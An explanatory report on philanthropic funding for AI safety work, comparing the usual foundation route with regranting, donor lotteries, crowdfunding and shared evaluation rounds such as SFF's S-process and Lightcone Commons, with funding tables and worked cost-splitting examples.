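# Regranting and crowdfunding platforms for AI safety projects

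## How AI safety projects are funded, and what these channels change

AI safety is research, policy work and training aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Charitable donations pay for much of this work outside companies and governments. Most of the money comes from a few very rich donors, whose professional advisers choose the grants. Regranting and crowdfunding platforms let other people choose: researchers who hold a budget, part-time evaluators, the winner of a lottery among donors, or anyone who likes a proposal on a public website.

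The sums have grown quickly. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers-advice nonprofit. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million. (80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is also its own main funder.)

### The usual route

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly directs the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its staff find most grantees themselves and only sometimes hold open calls for applications.

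Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how a grant is typically made. An employee, the grant investigator, notices a promising person or organization, talks with them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator usually spends one to three months looking into what the project would do, what might go wrong and how it would use grants of different sizes. This takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator then argues for the grant in a longer document, and managers often decide within a week or two. Coefficient generally recommends the grant to a partner such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does its own legal checks and sends the money. In 2024 payment took a median of 22 further days for American nonprofits and for individuals, and 76 days for universities abroad.

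Coefficient Giving has since shortened this process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Staff approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute, 12 days after their first conversation about it. Coefficient says staff time is still the main constraint on doing more.

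Other funders also have too few people to evaluate proposals. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. He put only 20 minutes into the estimate and had little confidence in it, but he had just spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient. Besides reading proposals, grantmakers look for founders, design funding programs and advise the organizations they support. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay proposals that plausibly deserved money, mostly because nobody had time to examine them.

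### Why small, new and unincorporated projects fit badly

A small grant can take nearly as much staff time to investigate as a large one. 80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, as expecting a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year. Moving $30 million would take 1,000 grants of $30,000, or about four every working day, but only ten grants of $3 million.

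Some funders avoid small grants. Manifund (2025), a charity that runs a regranting program and a crowdfunding site, wrote that Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, rarely considers grants of less than $200,000. Manifund has an interest in contrasting itself with Longview, though one of its regrantors that year also made grants at Longview.

New projects also give grantmakers little to judge. Grantmakers in AI safety seldom calculate a grant's value in detail. According to 80,000 Hours, they rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. A founder whom none of those peers has met therefore starts at a disadvantage.

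Small projects can still get funding from Coefficient. Certain senior staff can recommend smaller "discretionary" grants without the standard approval process. In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 to a summer program that some students were running on the side. That program became MATS, one of its best-known successes, which now trains around 100 researchers at a time.

A project's legal form can also make it harder to raise money. In the United States, donors can deduct a gift from their taxable income if it goes to a charity with 501(c)(3) status, named after a section of the tax code. Lone researchers and three-month-old groups seldom have that status. They can still raise money, but their donors get no deduction, which, as Nonprofit Quarterly notes, can deter most foundations and discourage individuals from making large gifts.

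The common remedy is a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that takes in donations for the project and pays them out. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) says the sponsor provides financial oversight and administrative support, and passes on the money under agreed terms. No statute defines the arrangement, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Primer*, but it is legal.

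Many wealthy donors keep their charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity, which makes the sponsor more important. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and later recommends grants, but the charity has legal control of the money, as the IRS explains. Under the U.S. Code (2023), any payment from such an account to a natural person is a taxable distribution, so a donor cannot sensibly use one to pay an independent researcher's salary directly. According to Manifund, most of these accounts support only established charities, and a grantee without charity status would otherwise have to find a sponsor alone. As a registered charity, Manifund can accept the donor's money, get a grant agreement signed and pay the researcher.

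Coefficient's partners can also pay individuals and, where the project has a charitable purpose, companies, so for the largest funder a project's legal form mainly adds work rather than ruling the project out. That work can still strain a small fund. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years a main source of small grants in the field, was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization in the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, made 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. An outgoing manager wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many of the most exciting grants, including those to individuals, companies and work close to policy, took disproportionate time and created disproportionate legal and reputational risk for the parent organization. The manager's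 other reasons for leaving included the appeal of other work and the arrival of other funders who now make many small grants.

One of those funders is BlueDot Impact, which began as a provider of AI safety courses. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year. It has salaried staff, and Coefficient is one of its main backers. A large foundation can therefore reach small projects by paying another organization to handle them, so the channels below need to offer an advantage over that option as well as over the foundation's own process.

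### Four other channels

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a person, called a regrantor, who decides which projects to fund. Most of Manifund's regrantors work in AI safety. Each has a budget of $100,000 or more and typically makes grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

In a shared evaluation round, several funders look at one pool of applications, and evaluators rank the projects for them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organized rounds with part-time evaluators since 2019, at first for a single funder. Habryka (2026) announced Lightcone Commons in July. It is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

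In a donor lottery, donors pool their money, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (2017), the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano ran the first donor lottery in late 2016. Winners of Giving What We Can's lottery have since advised on pots of up to $2 million.

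In open crowdfunding, a project's organizers post a public proposal and any donor can give to it directly. Manifund compares its listings to Kickstarter, a website where people pay for creative projects in advance.

The channels overlap. Manifund runs regranting and crowdfunding on one site, and regrantors account for $5.64 million of the $18 million it has sent to projects since it began. SFF and Lightcone Commons also let some individuals make quick grants from their own budgets between rounds.

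### How large the channels are

The fullest comparison of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), in the version of November 1.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 232 | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | not listed | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | not listed | $100m |
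| Astralis Foundation | not listed | not listed | $100m |
| SFF | $35m | 88 | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | not listed | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 27 | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | not listed | about $10m |
| Manifund | $6m | 144 | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the LTFF) | $1.2m | 20 | $4m |

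The 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion. Coefficient accounts for more than half of it, while SFF, Lightcone Commons and Manifund together account for $117 million, or roughly 6%. The combined amount from those three has nearly tripled since 2025, when their share was about 7%. The table has no row for donor lotteries.

The channels look much bigger when measured by the number of projects. SFF made 88 grants in 2025 and Manifund's donors and regrantors funded 144 projects, for a total of 232, the same number of grants as listed for Coefficient. The average amount was about $1.8 million at Coefficient, $390,000 at SFF and $41,000 at Manifund.

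These figures are rough, and Manifund calls many of them best guesses. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate for a program that has published no list of grantees, and Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in its first round but had published no results by November 1. Manifund projected its own $8 million from ten months of donations. The SFF figure covers its whole main round, including some grants unrelated to AI, and leaves out three smaller rounds that had not yet announced results.

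Some money also appears twice in the table. Coefficient's grants to BlueDot count for both organizations, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund with one manager, makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund also has a stake in the table it compiles, since it is listed there and competes for the same donors. But the errors would have to be very large to change the finding that the three channels provide a small share of the total. Without the OpenAI Foundation's entry, for example, their share would rise only to about 7%.

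A channel with 6% of the money could still matter a good deal if it finds projects that the large funders miss. It could also be just another way to apply for the same donors' money. People in the field disagree about whose money it is, because some of it comes from donors who already fund projects through the usual route. Moskovitz, for example, became SFF's second funder in 2026. They also disagree about how well people with other jobs spend the money compared with full-time grantmakers, how quickly it reaches projects, and what checks apply when one person can approve a grant alone.

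## The case for giving budgets to individual experts

The FTX Future Fund pioneered large-scale regranting in this field in 2022. The fund belonged to the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November of that year. It supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including many in AI safety. Its staff thought large funders do not always hear of the best opportunities, so they gave budgets to people outside the fund who might hear of them.

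### The Future Fund's experiment

According to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), the fund started with 21 regrantors. It planned to give them budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars, which would expire after six months. Regrantors had to think of their own ideas, handle all contact with grantees and ensure the quality of their work. The fund's staff then screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the fund's charitable mission. They were less likely to approve grants to organizations that the usual effective altruism funders already supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things.

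In April the fund expanded the program to more than 100 regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000, and set aside more than $100 million for them. FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. (Manifund later wrote that the program distributed about $100 million in total, which is close to the amount set aside.) Sixty of the grants, worth $11 million, were for AI. Staff usually approved a recommendation within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself, which gave regrantors a financial reason to pick projects the staff would like.

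The fund also held an open call that spring. It received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. Staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrantors' projects, and that these projects were about as good as those the fund found in other ways. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, soon enough for him to choose it over a job at a law firm.

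Staff also judged that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. This suggests that regrantors helped mostly by finding projects that staff had missed. But 11 large grants made up $23 million of the $31 million, while the 110 grants under $50,000 came to only $2 million, so the 80% figure could be right even if staff had doubts about every one of the small grants.

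More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while others had spent their whole budgets and received more. These were the staff's early impressions of their own program, about ten weeks after they expanded it. They had left a systematic review of grant quality for the autumn.

### Manifund's program and the path of one grant

Manifund began a smaller program in 2023, with 14 regrantors and budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of the roughly $2 million available. The Future Fund had kept its list of regrantors private, but Manifund published every grant with the regrantor's name and reasons. It also let anyone add money to a regrantor's budget. Its regrantors were volunteers, partly because Manifund's team suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives. For grants too sensitive to publish, Manifund advised people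 to use other funders, such as the LTFF or SFF.

The grants to AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI, show how the process works. A project starts with a public proposal on Manifund's website. The applicant usually writes it, but a regrantor can also write one on a recipient's behalf, according to Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*. (Manifold for Charity is Manifund's legal name.)

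Regrantors then offer money and explain their reasons in comments under the proposal. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, offered AI Digest $10,000 in June 2025 and wrote that he might well give more later. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, added $5,000. The largest supporter was Joel Becker, then at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. He gave $72,000 in four grants between July and December, and wrote that he was excited about ways to test AI systems outside the narrow tasks of existing benchmarks.

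The recipient signs a grant agreement, which limits the money to charitable purposes. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, approved AI Digest's proposal in a public comment and also gave $10,000 as a regrantor. Once the grant is approved, the money goes to the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it from there. The process can take less than a week from the regrantor's recommendation, according to Manifund (2025).

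AI Digest raised $98,000 on the site in this way. Any visitor could have contributed, but the four regrantors gave all but about $1,000.

### How much regrantors have given

In July 2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of the program, listed 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, made by 22 regrantors to 201 projects since 2023. The latest cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, included 146 of these grants, worth $2.0 million. Each regrantor's gift to a project counts as a separate grant, so AI Digest alone received seven.

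The mean grant in that cycle was about $14,000, but the median was only about $6,500. Many were grants that a foundation would struggle to process, such as $900 for a student to present research at a conference. Ten grants of $50,000 or more made up over 40% of the money. The largest was $200,000 from Nanda to Forethought, a group that studies how to handle the transition to a world with superintelligent AI.

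When Manifund announced the 2025 program, it named ten regrantors and said it had raised $2.25 million so far. Manifund (2026) later counted 13 regrantors. The public record lists 14 people who gave money during the cycle, but two of them gave only $100 each. Seven of the 14 were among the ten announced, and the other three announced regrantors made no grants. About 12 or 13 regrantors were therefore active.

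The record also shows a budget of $2.1 million, slightly less than the $2.25 million raised. Manifund asks large donors to add 5% for its operating costs. Taking that out leaves $2.14 million, which would explain the difference, although Manifund has not said so.

### The arguments for regranting

Regrantors can approve a grant alone, and they are personally responsible for how good it is. Manifund argues that this leads to more speculative grants than review by committee. If one committee member thinks a project is excellent but the others are unsure, the committee might reject it. Speculative grants make sense for a donor who expects most projects to achieve little but a few to succeed enough to make up for the rest. Manifund's favorite example is a 2023 grant to the research group Timaeus, which it says justified the whole program by itself.

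A grantmaker who had worked with the LTFF replied to the 2023 announcement that averaging several people's votes had worked well there, and that working in a team produced better grants. Manifund agreed that voting made sense for large grants, perhaps those above $100,000, but preferred speed for grants under about $20,000.

Regrantors often support the same projects. Seven of the eight best-funded projects in the 2025 cycle had support from at least two regrantors, and Forethought had support from five. This gives some protection against one person's mistake, but less than independent votes would, because regrantors read each other's comments. According to Manifund, two regrantors added money to Timaeus because a third had funded and endorsed it.

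Regrantors can also look for projects themselves, and because they already have the money, they can make someone a firm offer before that person has applied. Nanda, for instance, asked Forethought to apply. In 2023 Becker learned that Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, had ideas for experiments but was unsure whether to ask for the modest support they needed. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time, which Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs.

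Such finds may be less common than supporters hope. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker wrote that he had expected his wide network to give him an edge but found it largely unimportant. Only one of his grants came from asking contacts for recommendations, and only the grant to Long came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. Manifund considers Becker one of its most proactive regrantors, so others probably found even fewer of their grants this way.

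Manifund's broadest argument is that many people's "first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k." Grantmakers fund the most promising projects they know about first, so each further dollar goes to something a little less promising. Someone with a new budget starts with the best projects they know about through their own colleagues, city and specialty, so they can make a better grant than the professional even if their judgment is worse.

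For this to work, the new regrantor must know of good projects that the professional does not, and the professional must be running out of good projects. Hazell saw plausible proposals go unexamined at Coefficient, which suggests that professionals are not running out. But a shortage of staff time is also a reason to let more people make grants. Manifund made this argument to Coefficient in its *OpenPhil Grant Application*, saying that central grantmakers' time was the bottleneck.

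The comparison also favors many small budgets over a few large ones, because the projects left on a regrantor's list get weaker as the regrantor spends more.

Regrantors' spending in the 2025 cycle only partly fits the idea that experts find unknown projects. Manifund tells regrantors that good grants are often local, small and fast, and that large funders should already know any organization that has raised more than $1 million. Yet eight projects received more than half of the money, and some of them were well known in the field. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, received $135,000 from four regrantors. Two of them explained that Lightcone has trouble raising money from the usual funders.

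Manifund's guidance allows for grants like these, since a large funder may know about a project and still decline it, either to protect its reputation or because it misjudges the project. Regrantors can then offer a second opinion. That is useful too, but it depends on their willingness to disagree with large funders and has little to do with local knowledge.

According to Manifund, regranting should also be easier to expand than a foundation. A foundation that wants to make more grants must hire, train, manage and learn to trust new staff. Manifund can give an expert a budget and increase it if the grants look good. The expert also keeps their job. Manifund notes that good grantmakers are hard to hire because people with the right knowledge could be doing research or policy work themselves.

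Each regrantor moves little money, however. In the 2025 cycle, 13 regrantors gave an average of about $154,000 each over 15 months. It would take nearly 200 of them to give the $30 million that Coefficient expects from one new AI grantmaker in the first year. Regranting can therefore reach more small projects quickly, but increasing the total dollars is much harder. Budgets could be larger, as they were at the Future Fund, but most of the money there went to grants of $500,000 or more, which are large enough for a foundation's staff to investigate themselves.

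Not everyone who gets a budget uses it, either. Some regrantors at the Future Fund and three in Manifund's 2025 group were idle, and Manifund said at the start of its 2023 program that grants were coming more slowly than it had expected. A program needs to add more regrantors than it expects to be active, though adding them takes few resources.

Finally, Manifund argues that regranting produces useful information. Its regrantors publish their reasons, so other funders can learn from them. For example, Nanda gave $8,000 toward a review of AI safety research in 2024. Chen mentioned the project on an online forum, and Coefficient then paid for the rest, according to Manifund. The results of past grants also show who has good judgment, so Manifund can give those people larger budgets. It compares this to technology startups, where founders who succeed often become investors and help choose the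 next companies. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a startup investor eventually sees a profit or a loss, whereas Manifund has to decide for itself whether a grant went well.

### How Manifund chooses regrantors

Manifund calls choosing regrantors the most important decision that it and its donors make. For the 2025 program, it looked for people who had a record of spotting good projects or people early, and who had at least five hours a month to talk to applicants and write up grants. It wanted regrantors in different cities, research areas and kinds of organization. It also preferred people without easy access to other money, because someone who can already recommend grants to a rich donor may spend a budget on projects that would get funded anyway, so it mostly avoided existing grantmakers. Anyone could apply for a budget, and donors could nominate regrantors.

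The criteria for 2026 are similar, but Manifund has become keener on professional grantmakers. It wants to invite staff from Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic, another large funder, because they come across projects that are too small, too odd or off-topic for their employers. They would bring little new knowledge of the field, but they could approve grants to such projects.

In 2026 Manifund also published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors, though not all had agreed. At least 19 had already been Manifund regrantors or received its grants. The list makes sense if the aim is to reward people who have chosen well before, but it does less to reach new parts of the field. The category for people with interesting networks has only one person, a college student on leave, and Manifund admits that the list needs more such people.

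### Changes in 2026

Manifund set out to raise at least $2 million for its 2026 program, enough for 10 to 15 regrantors to start with $100,000 each. Its more ambitious target is $5 million, with $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each for 20 more. Those starting budgets total $4 million, which would leave money to increase the budgets of people who choose well. The later list of 34 names came with a different plan for the $2 million. Each person would get $50,000, which is closer to the "first $100k" argument. Manifund still asks donors to contribute 5% to its operating budget.

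The program is meant mainly for people who give $50,000 or more a year, care about AI safety and do not know the field well. They can support the whole program or choose particular regrantors.

Manifund now also offers self-funded regranting to people who have at least $50,000 to give in 2026 and want to choose the projects themselves. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and some now have their own money to give away. Manifund wants them to fund part of their own budgets. It tried the idea with the researcher Leo Gao, who launched a program of very small grants the same day he sent over his plan, according to *Find Funding Fast*.

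A fully self-funded regrantor is just a donor, since nobody has delegated the decision to them. Manifund mostly provides them with fiscal sponsorship and help with paperwork. They can also see proposals on the site and discuss them with other regrantors. The arguments about finding experts and trusting their judgment apply only if these donors are experts, as many employees of AI companies are.

Funders can also use Manifund to make loans and investments. Manifund thinks these suit companies better than grants, especially for sums of $100,000 or more, because they encourage companies to be careful with money. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, used the site to lend $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch. He also invested $400,000 in the company Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, which trains founders of AI security startups. Seldon Labs took an investment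 through Manifund using a standard startup contract, under which the investor pays now and receives shares later. Any repayment or profit normally goes back to the funder's Manifund account. Manifund also arranges purchases of specific work, such as a $10,000 agreement with a magazine for three long essays.

The Falcon Fund, which began in April 2026, gives one regrantor a larger pool of donors' money. Marcus Abramovitch, a former hedge fund manager who had a $100,000 regranting budget in 2023, makes all the decisions and takes no salary. The fund mainly supports animal welfare, with a particular focus on how advanced AI will affect animals, so only part of its work is close to AI safety. Manifund planned grants of $25,000 to $150,000, with decisions in less than a week, and hoped to raise $2 million by May 15.

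Progress has been slower than that. According to Manifund, the fund had given away $140,000 in five grants by late September, when it renewed its call for proposals and offered $500,000. On November 1 its page listed $272,000 in contributions, $163,000 of which had gone to three projects through the site.

Manifund had not published a separate total for the main regranting program by November 1, so the amount the program has raised in 2026 is unclear. The figure for the whole site, $7.05 million to about 167 projects since January, is a poor substitute because it covers every kind of donor. Zhang's fund alone made $2.77 million in grants through its Manifund account over the same period.

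## The case for several funders sharing evaluators

Regranting lets more people choose projects, but it does not settle which donor should pay for a project that several of them like. Shared evaluation rounds are meant to settle this, and they also let donors use other people's judgment while keeping control of their money until the end of the round.

### Donor chicken and the loss of control

Suppose two donors like a project that needs $100,000. Each would pay the whole amount rather than see the project fail, but would prefer that the other pay so they can spend their own money elsewhere. So both wait. Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, calls this "donor chicken." He argued in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023) that this adds to the weeks or months applicants already spend not knowing whether they have money, a delay that is especially burdensome for small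 experiments.

If two donors don't know each other's plans, both may fund the same project, leaving it with twice what it can use, or both may skip it because each assumes the other has paid. Two donors can sort this out with a phone call. Coordinating is much harder for ten donors looking at 200 applications, since ten donors make 45 pairs.

The other problem is control. A rich donor with little spare time can fund friends and acquaintances, set up a foundation, or give the money to a fund such as the LTFF. Habryka objected that donors to funds give up control and get little insight into the grants, especially since the LTFF had been publishing fewer explanations of them. He wrote in *Lightcone Commons* that foundations often drift away from what the philanthropist wanted and rarely attract the best evaluators. Habryka runs a competing service, so he has reason to stress these faults. But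 a donor to a fund cannot take the money back after seeing how the fund plans to spend it, whereas a donor in a shared round reads the applications and most of the evaluations first and can still withdraw.

### How the S-process works

SFF runs such a round using the S-process. The S stands for "simulation" because funders and evaluators can simulate many ways of delegating the money before they settle on one (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

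Each evaluator first reads the applications and draws a marginal value function for each project, a curve showing how much the next dollar is worth given what the project has already received. In SFF's 2021 round, evaluators chose the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. They could also draw a curve for an imaginary project called "hold," which meant saving the money for a later round. The units are arbitrary because the software only compares projects on the same evaluator's list.

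The software then gives each evaluator a budget and has them take turns. On each turn, it assigns a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) to whichever project ranks highest on that evaluator's curves, given what each project has received so far, including money from the other evaluators.

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $140,000 each. Ana thinks the first dollar to a research lab is worth 10, and that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. She thinks the first dollar to a training course is worth 5, falling in the same way to zero at $100,000. Acting alone, she would give the lab $100,000, after which the next dollar to either project is worth 5. She would then split her remaining $40,000 evenly, so the lab would get $120,000 in total and the course $20,000. Ben sees no value in the lab. He values the course as Ana values the lab, and a newsletter as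 she values the course, so alone he would give the course $120,000 and the newsletter $20,000.

When they take turns, Ana starts with the lab and Ben with the course. After 100 turns each, both projects have $100,000. According to Ana's curve, the course now has all the money it can use, so she gives the rest of her budget to the lab. Ben's choices stay the same.

This avoids giving the course more than Ben thought it should have, but Ben pays for all of it, even though Ana also thought it was worth some of her money. Lightspeed Grants, a round that Habryka's team ran in 2023, used a different algorithm to share such costs. The software first calculates what each evaluator would fund alone. Wherever their grants overlap, it divides the cost between them and refunds the difference. In the example, Ana and Ben both want to pay for the course's first $20,000, so each gets $10,000 back. They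 spend the refunds on whatever comes next on their own lists, which creates a little more overlap and another, smaller refund. The software repeats this until the refunds are close to zero.

| Project | Each acts alone | Taking turns | Refunding overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | $120,000 | $140,000 | $126,667 |
| Course | $140,000 | $120,000 | $126,667 |
| Newsletter | $20,000 | $20,000 | $26,667 |

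The total is $280,000 in each case, apart from rounding. The refunds help Ben's favorites, because Ana now pays half of the course's first $26,667.

Funders draw the same kind of curves for evaluators that evaluators draw for projects. A funder might trust Ana most for the first million dollars, then prefer to divide the next million between Ana and Ben. Funders can change these curves as they read the evaluators' notes and watch the evaluators argue, so an evaluator does not know until the end how much money they will direct.

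SFF's 2025 round shows how much difference this can make. It had a main track of six evaluators and two smaller tracks, for freedom and fairness projects, with three evaluators each. SFF expected the smaller tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the freedom track directed $14 million and the fairness track $1.8 million. The funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, could move millions of dollars toward the evaluators he found most convincing because he had not given each group a fixed budget.

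### Enthusiasm instead of consensus

A project in the S-process needs only one enthusiastic evaluator with money left to spend. SFF intends this, and tells readers not to treat its grants as the evaluators' average opinion. In 2025, for example, the freedom track supplied $1.56 million of the $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group, and the fairness track supplied nothing.

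This addresses the complaint about committees that Manifund uses to argue for regranting, and it adds a check that regranting lacks. Evaluators see each other's notes and debate their largest disagreements before the amounts become final. They can also publicly disown a grant, in which case SFF puts an asterisk beside the recipient's name. Ovelle Bio had two asterisks in 2025 and still received a recommendation for $667,000.

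The same feature is a weakness if a project could do harm, since one person's enthusiasm can outweigh several people's worries. In 2025, SFF gave the average view some weight by adding a simulated evaluator whose curves were the mean of everyone else's, which accounted for $3.6 million, about a tenth of the total.

The curves can also mislead. Suppose the budget runs out when the next dollar is worth 4. If a project's first dollar is worth 10 and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000, the project will get $60,000. If its founders convince the evaluator that they could find some use for $300,000, with the first dollar still worth 10, they will get $180,000. Applicants gain by asking for a lot. An evaluator can bend the curve to correct for this, but only if they notice the problem.

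### Splitting the bill between funders

With a single funder, as in SFF's 2025 round, the S-process can solve the problem of control, but donor chicken doesn't arise because there is nobody else to wait for. Lightcone Commons is built for many funders, and its method of dividing costs is easier to follow than the refunds at Lightspeed Grants. Each funder submits the order in which they would like to spend their money. When several want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount each wants the project to have.

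Say funder A has $2 million and wants a project to receive $100,000. Funder B has $1 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They divide the first $100,000 two to one, so A pays $66,667 and B pays $33,333. B also pays the remaining $50,000, because only B wants the project to receive more than $100,000.

| | Funder A | Funder B | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 | $100,000 |
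| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |

Compared with paying alone, A saves $33,333 and B saves $66,667, and the savings go to the next projects on their lists. Neither gains time or money by waiting for the other to move first, because the software recalculates everyone's share whenever anyone changes a budget or a list.

However, the rule works only if funders are honest about what they want. If A is confident that B will support the project anyway, A can leave it off the list. B then pays the full $150,000, and A has $66,667 more to spend elsewhere. But B can reason the same way about A, so they are playing donor chicken again, and if both leave the project out, it gets nothing.

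A could also bring only half of the $2 million to the round and give away the rest privately. The two funders would then have equal budgets and split the first $100,000 evenly, so A would pay $50,000 and B $100,000. A would save $16,667 without hiding any opinion about the project.

Lightcone Commons has some protection against this. If a funder changes their final budget or list, all the others may change theirs in response, and the round closes only when everyone approves the result. If funders keep making changes without reaching agreement, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder. Once the lists are final, funders have two months to pay, and anyone who doesn't can never take part again.

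Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is one of the platform's evaluators, thinks playing honestly works well enough and that anyone gaming the system would be obvious. That seems right for a funder who drops a popular project on the last day, but a funder who never lists the project looks the same as one who doesn't like it. Habryka named only eight funders in his launch announcement, and a group that small will probably learn each other's tastes by meeting every three months. The risk of gaming would grow if dozens of strangers joined.

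### From SFF to Lightspeed Grants

SFF began in 2019 and, according to *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March*, took over most of the grantmaking of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on threats to humanity's survival. For the first half of 2020, SFF planned to give between $0.8 million and $1.5 million, and only to charities. Its evaluators allocated $9.6 million in one round in 2021, and $34.3 million in 2025.

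The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes months to complete a funding round, so it added speculation grants for projects that need money sooner. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* listed about 40 budget holders in February 2025, with roughly $20 million between them, up from $4 million at the start. Each of them can approve a grant alone. SFF later subtracts that grant from whatever the main round recommends for the same project. If a budget holder gives a project $50,000 and the round recommends $120,000, the project gets another $70,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the project keeps the $50,000 but gets nothing more.

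The size of a budget holder's future budget depends on how the next round's evaluators rate their grants. SFF's own example starts with a budget of $200,000, from which the holder makes a grant of $50,000. The evaluators compare that money with the best dollar in the whole round, which counts as worth exactly $1, and decide that the grant was worth $33,000. Tallinn then chooses how much to put back into all the budgets together. If he puts back three times the combined value of the grants, this holder receives $99,000:

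$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000

If he put back only the combined value, the holder would receive $33,000 and end up with $183,000. A budget can therefore shrink even after a fairly good grant. Budget holders who are also evaluators take no part in rating their own grants.

SFF calls these claims on a future budget "impact futures," but the ratings come at the next round, before most projects have had time to achieve much, so they mainly reward budget holders for predicting what the evaluators will like. The Future Fund's payments gave its regrantors a similar incentive. SFF points out that budget holders can still fund things the evaluators are unlikely to value if they are willing to have a smaller budget afterward.

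Speculation grants have also become the normal way into the main round. A project that receives one is guaranteed consideration. Evaluators can add an application without one, but rarely do. According to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure is not a success rate, since it doesn't show how many applicants were turned away.

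SFF's evaluations can also help donors outside the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what its evaluators would have funded with more money than Tallinn provided. In 2025, SFF also began offering matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to add to other people's donations at a set rate, such as one dollar for each dollar given. These pledges made up $9.7 million of that year's recommendations.

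Habryka had been an evaluator for SFF and a grantmaker at the LTFF, and thought both could treat applicants better. In June 2023 his team launched Lightspeed Grants, with Tallinn as the main funder. Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $5 million, and the form was supposed to take no more than two hours. Lightspeed received about 600 requests totaling roughly $150 million. Habryka thought $15 million to $20 million of this met the standard he had used at SFF and the LTFF, and guessed he could have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time.

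The round's final total was $9.62 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reported later that year. That was about 6% of the money requested and about half to two-thirds of what Habryka had already found worth funding. The grants ranged from $1,000 for work on AI and biology policy to $493,000 for the research group Orthogonal. SFF was running its own round at the same time, with many of the same applicants and the same main funder, so it waited for Lightspeed's grant amounts and considered them when setting its own.

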